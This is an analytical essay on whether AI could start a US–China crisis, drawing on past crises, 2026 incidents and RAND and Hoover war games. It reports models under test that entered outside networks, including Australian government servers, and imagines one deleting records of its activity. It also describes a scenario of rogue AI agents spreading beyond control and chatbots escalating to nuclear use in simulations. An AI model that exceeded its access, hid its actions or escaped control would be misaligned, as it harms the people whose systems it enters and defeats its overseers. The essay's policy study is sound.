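An apology wouldn't resolve a crisis over an AGI breakthrough. In 2001, Beijing could accept a letter and send the American crew home because the collision was over. A lead in AGI would keep growing, which creates a commitment problem. American carriers could leave the waters near Taiwan, but a country leading in AGI could back down only by slowing or sharing its work. In this respect, a crisis over AGI would resemble the disputes over nuclear programs.

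A crisis over AI would also resemble past crises in how little each side knew about the other's progress. American satellites photographed a test tower in the Chinese desert, but analysts still misjudged when China would test its bomb. An AI program has no test tower, so a rival's progress would be even harder to judge. But poor information is also a reason not to attack. Robert Johnson worried that bombers would miss undiscovered facilities, and copies of an AI model would be much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

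Neither past US–China crises nor past preventive strikes include a shift in power as fast as the one Brundage expects from AI, over weeks or months. American officials had more than a year to discuss China's bomb, long enough for Robert Johnson to write a study of more than 200 pages and for his conclusions to reach the secretary of state. The two governments settled the 2001 crisis within days, but the facts were much simpler than those about a rival's AI would be.

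The seven US–China crises are a better guide to the risk of nuclear retaliation than the preventive strikes, because five of the crises were between nuclear powers. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them, whereas China now has several hundred. An attacker might still hope that sabotage would not provoke a nuclear response. Iran's enemies used sabotage for years before they bombed it, and a campaign against an AI program would probably start with sabotage too.

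The cases most like an AGI breakthrough are therefore those in which one great power considered attacking another's nuclear program. There are three well-known ones, counting the years of the American nuclear monopoly:

- the United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–49
- the United States against China, 1963–64
- the Soviet Union against China, 1969.

None of the three cases led to an attack. From that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an attack in the next such case at 20%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 63%. Three cases are too few to show whether the AI-focused analysts or the specialists are closer to the truth. The target already had nuclear weapons only in the 1969 case. Because China and the United States both have them today, the risk of either attacking the other is probably lower than 20%.

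The estimate also applies only once leaders are seriously considering an attack, which neither government is known to have done over AI. If an analyst thought there was a 30% chance of leaders considering one by 2035, and a 20% chance that they would then attack, the overall chance of an attack would be 6%. Even then, the attack might be sabotage that did not lead to war.

Governments have been readier to consider attacking a rival's nuclear program when the two countries were already fighting or close to it. The Soviet threat against China in 1969 followed months of border clashes. President Johnson ruled out an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities in 1964, but less than two months later, in November, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Joint Chiefs that the facilities would be worth targeting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. An attack on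 AI facilities may therefore be most likely during a crisis over Taiwan. If either government feared the other's AI by then, the risk of war in that crisis could be higher than an estimate based on the previous seven crises.

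## Recorded incidents in which AI could have set off a crisis

AI caused none of the seven US–China crises since 1954, so they show only by analogy how AI might start one. Events in 2026 provided more direct evidence. In one, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

### The Chinese ship

The incident took place while the United States was at war with Iran, partly over Iran's nuclear program. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) puts the American force in the region at more than 50,000. On May 20, Marines boarded an Iranian-flagged oil tanker that they suspected of trying to break an American blockade. A report of nuclear cargo on a ship in the Middle East therefore concerned one of the war's main aims, and it reached a military that was boarding ships that spring.

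The report came from an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

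The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders began to plan an interception. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

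The public learned of this months later, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) on September 18, six days before Xi's visit to Washington. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted strict standards to keep AI errors out of intelligence reports, particularly reports that might prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary".

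The Chinese reaction was mild. Feng (2026), in the *Global Times* article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wanted the two governments to stop technical failures from growing into security crises and said they could do so without sharing algorithms or military models. Hu Xijin, the paper's former editor, had reacted far more angrily to talk of bombing Chinese data centers. Chinese commentators may have cared more about hostile plans than about a mistake, though Beijing also had reason to keep the mood calm just before a summit.

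### What is still unknown

Four anonymous people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them described the preparations to board. One of those two and "another source", who may have been a fifth person, said aircraft were in the air, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only one person said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

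Dozens of retellings add no confirmation if they all depend on CNN's sources, and some introduce mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, for example, wrongly says that the analyst discovered the report came from AI. The letter from Senators Warner and Reed also cites public reports and doesn't confirm the story, though they might have known if it was false, since they are the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces.

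CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN also did not say where the ship was going. It is also unclear how senior an officer had approved the boarding and whether Beijing noticed the preparations.

If the ship was carrying precision machine tools, which factories use for both civilian and nuclear work, a human analyst could have made the same mistake as the chatbot. If it was carrying furniture, the chatbot's error was much stranger, and people should have caught it sooner.

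### How close the incident came to war

The United States came close to boarding a ship, which is several steps short of a war with China. CNN wrote that an operation "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". For that to happen, the boarding would have had to go ahead, and either someone would have had to die or Beijing would have had to decide that the boarding itself called for force. China would then have had to attack American forces, the United States to hit back, and both governments to keep fighting.

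A similar accusation in 1993 ended peacefully. Washington said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until China agreed to a search in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such chemicals, and Washington refused to apologize. Many Chinese still resent the incident. The 2001 collision did not lead to fighting either, even though a Chinese pilot died.

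China could also have responded peacefully in 2026 by demanding compensation, restricting exports or canceling talks. Trump's visit to Beijing in May gave both governments a reason to contain a dispute that spring. The mention of a manifest suggests a merchant ship. The law of naval warfare allows a country at war to search neutral merchant ships for contraband, so Washington would have had at least an arguable legal case. Boarding a Chinese warship would have been far more dangerous.

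With invented numbers, suppose that a boarding had a 10% chance of killing someone, that China would answer a death with military force 10% of the time, and that such fighting had a 20% chance of becoming a war. The risk of war from the boarding would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Doubling each of the three chances would raise the risk eightfold, to 1.6%. Even at 1.6%, the source who spoke of almost starting a war was exaggerating. But ten mistaken boardings a year, at 0.2% each, would create an annual risk of war of about 2%, roughly twice the rate implied by the seven past crises.

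The location also helped, because the Middle East is far from China, and a suspicious cargo gives commanders hours or days to decide. If a chatbot wrongly reported that Chinese ferries were loading troops for Taiwan, American commanders might have much less time to check, and Chinese forces would be close enough to respond at once to any American action.

### Why the error got so far

American intelligence was wrong about the *Yinhe* without using a chatbot, but AI can make such false reports more common by making it easier to look for threats. Suppose a chatbot checks 10,000 manifests and wrongly flags one harmless cargo in every 1,000. That produces about ten false alarms. If one ship is carrying nuclear components and the chatbot flags it too, ten of the eleven alarms are still false. An analyst who considered only that the chatbot was right 99.9% of the time would trust each alarm far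 too much.

AI also made the mistake harder to see. Officers take the format of an intelligence report as a sign that a trained person has compared sources and judged their reliability. Here, no one had done enough of that work on the chatbot's guess, but Schuler notes that the second use of AI apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

People stopped the operation in time, which is more reassuring if officials always check the underlying intelligence before a boarding than if one of them happened to be curious. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output across the military and intelligence agencies, and officials said different parts of the government used different tools under different safety rules.

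Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also describes targeting as a neglected career, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military spent two decades on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If AI produces more possible targets for the same number of trained people, each target gets less attention.

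The Pentagon is nevertheless rolling out AI quickly. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and to give three million military and civilian personnel leading models for use with both secret and public information. Officials justify the hurry by saying that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. That fear encouraged the kind of haste that nearly led to a confrontation with China. The senators criticized this approach for putting speed ahead of oversight. They also cited public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data for an American strike in Minab, Iran. If the reports are right, nobody caught the error before the attack.

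A week after CNN's report, Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel could not have prevented the boarding, because the officers planning it didn't know their intelligence came from a chatbot. The channel might have helped afterwards by giving Washington a quick way to admit the mistake, if American officials were willing to do so.

### Models under test that entered outside networks

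AI can also cause an incident before it is deployed. Disclosures in 2026 revealed that models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had entered networks outside the companies, including Australian government servers. Australia is a close US ally and shares intelligence with Washington, so its officials could ask what had happened and had good reason to believe the answer.

Chinese officials would have less reason to believe that an intrusion was an accident. If they traced one to an American AI company, they would have to decide whether a test had gone wrong or the company was helping American spies. The second explanation would be plausible because the National Security Agency has access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An American denial would do little to rule it out, because Washington would also deny an operation it had ordered.

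The model's behavior might not reveal the intent either. A spy and a badly supervised model breaking into a server might both look for weak passwords, copy files and move on to other machines, because those steps work. If the model also deleted records of its activity, investigators would probably take that as a sign of human planning.

The two governments have long tolerated a lot of hacking. In 2015, American officials blamed China for stealing the personnel records of more than 21 million people and responded with diplomacy. An AI model that read files at a Chinese ministry would probably cause a protest, not a military alert. Hacking the systems that control China's missiles would be much more serious, because Chinese leaders might see it as preparation for a first strike.

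Washington could give Beijing the company's records of the test to show that such an intrusion was an accident. The records would be more convincing than a denial because they would be hard to fake and would give away sensitive information, including which software flaws the model had found and how capable it was. The company might object, and the NSA might want to keep the same flaws secret for its own use. While American officials argued about this, Chinese officials would be deciding how to respond without the best evidence that the intrusion was an accident.

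A government might also suspect a rival of helping someone who had only used the rival's AI. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked user used Anthropic's Claude to collect information on the positions of American naval forces and look for weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. Anthropic says it stopped the user. If the user had chosen a Chinese model and an American ship had then been hit, some officials in Washington would surely have asked whether Beijing was involved.

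### Data centers in the Iran war

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These attacks, like the reported strikes on data centers in Tehran and Dubai, showed that a government at war may target the buildings AI depends on.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers were not attempts to stop AGI. The data centers run ordinary business software as well as AI, and Iran had other reasons to hit them. The United States was bombing Iran, and the Gulf states are American partners whose economies depend on being safe places to do business.

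The strikes lend some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence, which relies on AI facilities being vulnerable. A data center is large, needs outside power and cannot move, so even a country much weaker than the United States was able to hit several. But the theory also requires a state to be willing to attack in peacetime. Iran was already being bombed when it struck, and it had no nuclear peace with the United States to lose. China would risk nuclear war by attacking American data centers.

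Attacks by a third country in a regional war could still affect relations between the United States and China. American companies are building very large AI data centers in the Gulf, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China, so an attack could destroy equipment that matters to either power. If Washington then learned that the attacker had used Chinese satellite images, it would have to decide whether Beijing had meant to slow American AI.

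### Which expectations the incidents support

| Incident | Kind | Connection with AGI | Consequence between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Error in military use of AI | None | Preparations for a boarding, which officials stopped |
| Models entering outside networks | Accident in AI development | Companies were testing advanced models | None known |
| Strikes on Gulf data centers | Deliberate attack on AI infrastructure | None known | None known |

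The ship incident is a problem for specialists who leave AI out of their models, because a chatbot's mistake brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. The mistake would have been just as dangerous if nobody had ever tried to build AGI. But specialists have long studied how bad intelligence and encounters at sea can start crises, so they could add AI to their models as a new source of false alarms without accepting any of Aschenbrenner's claims about superintelligence.

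AI-focused analysts can claim partial support from the same incident. Brundage warned that countries afraid of losing a race would neglect safety, and the Pentagon's haste fits that warning. But this race was to use AI, which is the competition that Chan and other China specialists consider most important.

The network intrusions fit the AI-focused analysts' expectations better than the China specialists'. Brundage's list of possible crises includes the loss of human control over an AI system, while the surveys of Taiwan specialists did not cover such accidents. The specialists have so far been right that advances in AI would not lead to military action between the two powers, but the intrusions were an easy test of that view because the known victims did not include a Chinese missile base.

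The data center strikes best fit Mueller's view that a war with other causes could spread to AI facilities. None of the incidents involved a government using force because it feared a rival's AGI. The specialists would expect this, but so would many AI-focused analysts, who don't expect such an attack until AGI is closer.

Nobody can yet calculate how often such incidents occur. The ship incident became public only because several people talked to reporters, and a government that finds a foreign AI model in its network may prefer to keep it secret. The senators asked investigators to find out whether the military had concealed other serious failures of AI targeting. A full count of those failures, including ones that officers caught early, would show whether the ship incident was a rare accident or one of many false alarms.

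## Exercises and simulations of AI crises

The incidents of 2026 ended before the leaders of either country had to decide whether to use force. Researchers can study that decision through tabletop exercises, in which a facilitator describes a crisis to people playing officials, who then discuss what to do. Unlike the war games about Taiwan, many of these exercises have no rules for deciding who wins a battle.

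According to War on the Rocks, strategists have long relied on games to study nuclear war because they have no wars between nuclear states to observe. How players reach a decision can be as informative as the decision itself. For example, a player who insists on calling Beijing before putting forces on alert, and explains why, may reveal an assumption that a survey would miss.

Like the Taiwan war games, these exercises can't show how likely their scenarios are. If every group recommended bombing a data center after learning that AGI was a month away, we would learn something about how people reason in that situation, but not whether it will ever occur. Girven, who works on RAND's AGI exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness."

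### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND ran 52 sessions of its "Day After AGI" exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. One scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack that could lead to war with China. Predd and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time.

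Each session lasted two hours. The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and the facilitator played the national security advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Officials filled all 11 places in the fourth session, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. RAND chose people mainly for their work on AI or national security and did not list knowledge of China among its criteria.

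In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

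All four groups spent part of the first turn debating who was behind the attack. Their advice about China depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

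The participants saw that rapid mobilization near Taiwan would make it very hard to get China's help against the AI.

All four groups called cooperation with China vital once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, and they wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand. They still did not trust China, and also asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the chaos.

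### What the players' advice implies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mobilizing against China would do 30 units of harm if China was innocent, and that asking for its help would do 10 units of harm if China was guilty. If p is the probability that China was responsible, mobilizing is the better choice when

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 30,

or when p is above 75%. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. If the danger of further attacks raised the cost of wrongly trusting China from 10 to 30, the threshold would fall to 50%. Fear of a second attack could therefore lead to a confrontation even if the evidence against China had not changed.

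In RAND's scenario, the players learn for certain what happened after a week. In a real crisis, investigators might still disagree, and Beijing might suspect that Washington had invented the rogue AI to hide its own operation.

The players also wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some of the infected machines would presumably have been in China, so an American attack on the AI could have looked to Beijing like an attack on China.

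RAND's summary of the scenario doesn't mention Taiwan, but the participants raised it. China specialists could take this as a sign that Taiwan would shape American decisions even in a crisis that began with AI. AI-focused analysts could reply that an AI accident had made American officials think about mobilizing against China. The exercise supports both points, and suggests that models of war risk will miss some of the danger if they treat AI and Taiwan separately.

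The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a step toward the back channel the players wanted, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they have to use the channel. One Robot Insurgency group also warned that a rogue AI that had spread this widely would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so the channel would need to work without that network.

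### Exercises about the race itself

The United States and China face a common enemy in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, but they are rivals in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. In the six sessions that Predd and colleagues describe, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

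Players who expected a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice and took more seriously options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. How much time the players thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

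These results fit Mueller's claim that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts, but they don't prove that the beliefs caused the advice. People who already distrusted China may have been more inclined to believe that AGI would give it a lasting advantage. To test whether the beliefs shaped the advice, RAND would have to give some groups intelligence suggesting a first-mover advantage and others intelligence suggesting there is none, then compare their advice.

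RAND has also built a game called Breakwater about the risk of instability in the rivalry. Abby Doll, who co-wrote the 2026 report on it, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, has also written on air base defense, the army's role in the Indo-Pacific and deterrence through unpredictable military operations (*Abby Doll — Publications*). Breakwater therefore applies military expertise to a question that AI-focused analysts have emphasized. The report's subtitle calls its findings "initial observations". Designers often adjust a game after its first sessions, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency, so early observations deserve less weight than patterns that hold across many sessions.

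Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, provides a longer record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilizing, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to align with those of their countries. Forty-three games are enough to show recurring patterns in play, but a game about an AI race may encourage people to race, and facilitators may best remember the sessions that fit their expectations.

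### China specialists playing Beijing

In the fall of 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a game in Washington in which political staffers and China policy specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A journalist who took part describes it in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

The scenario begins in May 2026, when the United States announces a missile sale to Taiwan. China holds large exercises, an American aircraft carrier arrives with Australian and Japanese forces, and a Chinese maritime militia fires on an American helicopter. A Chinese naval commander then asks permission to switch on an AI system that can coordinate the defenses of every ship in the area and return fire. The system was right 95% of the time in tests. At that rate, it would misjudge about five of every 100 approaching ships and aircraft.

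The players let the commander use the system but required a person to approve each shot. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing several people aboard. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and President Trump was reportedly close to declaring a formal alliance with the island. Every group kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became.

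The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence that such a system would fail. The players' caution is more informative, because they chose it. It counts somewhat against Brundage's fear of a "flash war", which requires commanders to give up control. But the players were not facing real missiles. *Algorithmic Stability*, an older CSIS study, found that not knowing a rival's algorithms raised the risk of escalation only once fighting had begun, which is when commanders would be most tempted to let the system fire by itself.

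In July 2026, CSIS also ran a Taiwan war game involving AI, in which members of the House of Representatives considered how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In both the CSIS and Hoover games, AI makes an existing dispute more dangerous, as China specialists would expect. Neither game tests whether fear of AGI alone could start a crisis.

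The players in the Hoover game knew a lot about China but were not Chinese officials. No published exercise on an AI crisis appears to have had Chinese officials playing their own government. Chinese experts do discuss AI with Americans, and Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, has held many rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings. In 2026, one of the center's scholars proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

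Chatbots are a cheap, always available substitute for Chinese players, but a King's College London study found that they were very likely to threaten nuclear use and to use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated wars. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war games, has seen similar results, although other researchers have made the models less aggressive by changing their instructions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should base policy on such games without evidence of their safety that outsiders can check. When a chatbot both plays Beijing and referees, it determines what China tries and whether those actions succeed, so people can mistake the chatbot's tendencies for facts about the world.

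### Design choices that affect the results

Two Moonshots tells players that China has a budget and a deadline for AGI, a premise China specialists dispute. China's real five-year plan has neither. The players asked whether the technical claims were true, but they still had to advise the president based on the scenario. CNAS warns that AGI may emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival and nothing for outsiders to observe. In that case, officials might never receive an announcement like the one in the exercise.

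RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that world politics has hardly changed. This keeps attention on AI, but without a second version in which AI progress is ordinary, nobody can tell how much of their advice the players would have given in any crisis with China.

In Robot Insurgency, all the participants played on the American side, so the groups could agree that cooperation with China was vital without finding out whether China would cooperate. Beijing has often been slow to talk in real crises. A Chinese team might have refused a call, demanded that American forces withdraw first, or asked for proof that Washington had not made the AI.

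Americans who play Chinese leaders bring their own assumptions. Krejsa played this role informally when he imagined how Xi would see an American lead. A China specialist in the same role might worry more about Taiwan's next election. The Hoover players' caution may reflect American attitudes to automated weapons, although China has agreed with the United States that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The purges have also made the game's group of vice chairs out of date.

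Robot Insurgency mostly left out domestic politics. Nobody played Congress, an AI company or the president, and only two of the four groups chose to discuss the public's reaction. A real president would probably face strong pressure to retaliate for 26 deaths before anyone knew who was responsible. RAND does study domestic upheaval, and a November 2026 report by Sytsma draws on 26 games about AI-driven economic disruption. In a real crisis, a government might face job losses and a suspected Chinese attack at the same time.

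### A design that would test both groups

Researchers could compare four versions of one US–China crisis by assigning groups to them at random. Half the groups would learn that an American company was probably months from AGI, and the other half would see ordinary AI progress. In each half, some groups would also face a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The table uses invented numbers to show how often people who hold each view might expect a group to recommend force.

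| Version | AI-focused view | Specialists' view |
|---|---|---|
| No Taiwan crisis, ordinary AI progress | 5% | 5% |
| No Taiwan crisis, AGI probably near | 35% | 5% |
| Taiwan crisis, ordinary AI progress | 35% | 35% |
| Taiwan crisis, AGI probably near | 65% | 35% |

On the AI-focused view, news of AGI raises the average from 20% to 50%, while on the China specialists' view it makes no difference. With about 80 games, 20 of each version, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

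AGI might also matter only during a Taiwan crisis, in which case the four figures would be 5%, 5%, 35% and 65%. Distinguishing this pattern from the others would take about 200 games, because the researchers would have to compare the effect of AGI with and without the crisis. RAND's first 52 sessions took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 27 hours each. With two teams per game, one for each country, 80 games would take about 4,300 hours. That is a lot of time, but RAND has already run hundreds of simulations.

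Each game should have separate American and Chinese teams. China specialists would play the Chinese team in half the games and AI-focused analysts in the other half. If only the AI-focused analysts attacked American data centers, the attacks would be better evidence of those analysts' assumptions than of how China would behave. Before playing, everyone would estimate the chance of war with and without AGI, so researchers could check whether players acted on their stated beliefs.

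The players would get incomplete and sometimes contradictory intelligence about AGI, and could delay a decision while they looked for more. Some players would represent Congress, Taiwan's government and the AI companies. Referees who didn't know the purpose of the study would classify each recommendation, with sabotage, a blockade and missile strikes as separate categories.

The percentages from such games would not be probabilities of war. Differences between the four versions would be more reliable, because the same artificial conditions would affect all of them. Researchers in Beijing could test whether the Chinese teams were realistic by running the same four versions with Chinese players and exchanging results with the American researchers. Neither government would have to let its officials play in front of the other's.

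## Evidence that the two groups work apart

A game that puts China specialists on one team and AI-focused analysts on another is based on the assumption that they know different things. The two groups may also rarely learn from each other. If they disagree about the risk of war for these reasons, discussion should narrow the gap, and people who know both fields should give estimates between those of the two groups.

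The way each group chose participants for its own research suggests some separation. Kavanagh excluded people who worked narrowly on technology from her Taiwan survey, and RAND did not list knowledge of China among its criteria for choosing players in Robot Insurgency.

### Training, language and access

Few Americans now study in China. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2025) counts those who do so for academic credit.

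| Academic year | Americans studying in China |
|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

In 2023/24 there were about 159 Chinese students in the United States for every American student in China. Counts of the Americans vary by source. Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that former ambassador Burns described a count of 1,104, based on asking Chinese universities.

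The pandemic caused the initial collapse in American study in China, but both governments have slowed the recovery. USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), based on a working group's consultations with more than 50 organizations and individuals, reports that Washington has suspended or closed several programs that funded study in China, including Fulbright fellowships there. China refuses visas to some scholars because of what they study. Many American students also believe that time in China will prevent them from getting a security clearance, which gives those most interested in government work a reason to stay away.

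Training someone in both AI and China studies may be especially hard. American universities' security rules mainly target science and engineering, although USCET finds that they now discourage research on China in every discipline. A political scientist who wants to study village elections has to deal with these rules as well as Chinese restrictions, but an AI researcher who wants to spend a year at a Chinese laboratory would face the rules at their strictest.

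These figures can't explain much of today's disagreement, because most of the specialists now writing about China trained before 2019. USCET expects the shortage to become critical within a decade, as these specialists retire. The number of Americans studying in Taiwan reached a record in 2024/25 (Childs 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*). They can learn the language there, but not how a Chinese ministry or AI company works day to day.

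The best evidence about language on the AI side comes from a reading list for effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. In *China x AI Reference list*, Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) expect that most of their readers can't read Chinese easily, and warn those without language skills or experience of China against forming very strong views. Machine translation helps, but it doesn't show why an official chose one phrase over another, and Beijing's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese. For example, a reader who saw only "AGI" in a translated plan would not know that the Chinese term might mean general-purpose software.

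Knowing the language isn't enough either. Messingschlager, in *Lost in translation*, argues that Western governments employ many Mandarin speakers and still misread Beijing because they lack people who can put a statement in its historical context. Many Western commentators, for instance, took Xi's "common prosperity" campaign of 2021 for a return to Maoism, while Chinese officials were saying it did not mean robbing the rich. Messingschlager is a historian of China who wants governments to consult independent academics, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the example is fair.

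Access to China can also bias the specialists. Messingschlager notes that critical scholars often lose access to their research sites, and that China imposed sanctions on MERICS, a German research institute. The people who can still interview Chinese officials may therefore be those whose work offends Beijing least, and they may hear a more reassuring account of its intentions than others would. However, most members of the USCET group met officials and scholars in Beijing in December 2025 and found many Chinese academics eager to host Americans.

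### Who reads whom

The reading list also suggests that AI-focused newcomers do read China specialists. Its section on China's broad approach to AI policy has nine main entries, and Jeffrey Ding wrote, translated or gave an interview for four of them. He also commented on a draft of the list. This suggests that a few people account for much of the exchange between the fields, so if Ding is wrong about how slowly technology spreads, many AI-focused readers could adopt the same mistake. But nine entries in one list are a tiny sample, and people don't read everything on a reading list.

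Citations also go in the other direction. Fearon cites Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks, but only as examples of a claim he rejects. Clark, who works in the AI industry, quotes Burdette and Demelash's research on preventive war at length.

Reference lists would give a more systematic measure. A researcher could count how many sources in each of two AI-focused reports and two reports by China specialists come from the other field. Four reports would be too few to support a general conclusion, because one unusually well-read author could change the result. A low count might also be harmless, since research on Chinese landing craft doesn't require citing METR.

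### How careers and money sort people

People who expect AGI soon have a strong reason to work on AI, which alone can create two groups with very different opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 young analysts expect AGI within ten years. Half of those 200 go into AI work, as do 5% of the other 800. The AI field then has 140 people, 71% of whom expect AGI within ten years, compared with 12% of the other 860 analysts. Much of the agreement within each field therefore exists before anyone learns anything on the job, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears.

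The same thing presumably happens in China studies. Someone who thinks history and Party politics explain what Beijing does is more likely to spend years studying them than someone who expects AI to far outweigh them.

Their jobs then strengthen these habits. A China specialist earns a reputation by knowing cases in detail, such as why Beijing stopped its exercises in March 1996, and by noticing when a general theory doesn't fit them. AI-focused analysts have to reason about systems that don't exist yet, so they rely more on trends and multi-step arguments. Each group can reasonably find the other's evidence weak. Messingschlager adds that government offices reward speed over reflection and discourage dissent, and that secrecy rules keep analysts from seeing what colleagues in other departments know. Outsiders face a similar problem when AI companies keep their best models secret.

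Funders influence which questions get studied. The volume by Kreps and colleagues lists eight sources of gifts to RAND's AGI initiative, including Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. It gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much the initiative depends on any one donor. Under RAND's rules, donors have no influence over findings. The volume supports this, since donors who worry about AI helped pay for Fearon's argument that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. But without their money, fewer scholars of war would have written about AGI.

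Specialists' employers have preferences too. Defense Priorities and the Quincy Institute, for example, favor military restraint. AI companies gain from talk of a race with China. RAND's disclosure makes its possible biases easier to examine than those of an institute that discloses less, and it would be unfair to treat that openness as a sign of greater bias.

A shared network can have the same effect as a shared funder. The Atlantic Council drew the experts for its survey from its own network, and 70% of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force (*Global Foresight 2036*, 2026). People a think tank already knows are likely to agree with one another more than strangers would.

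### An experiment in disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in spring 2023. AI experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other in a forecasting tournament the year before, and some readers of the results suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments.

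For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly and had them read, debate and make forecasts for eight weeks. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
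| Members | Nine superforecasters and two experts | Eleven experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
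| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

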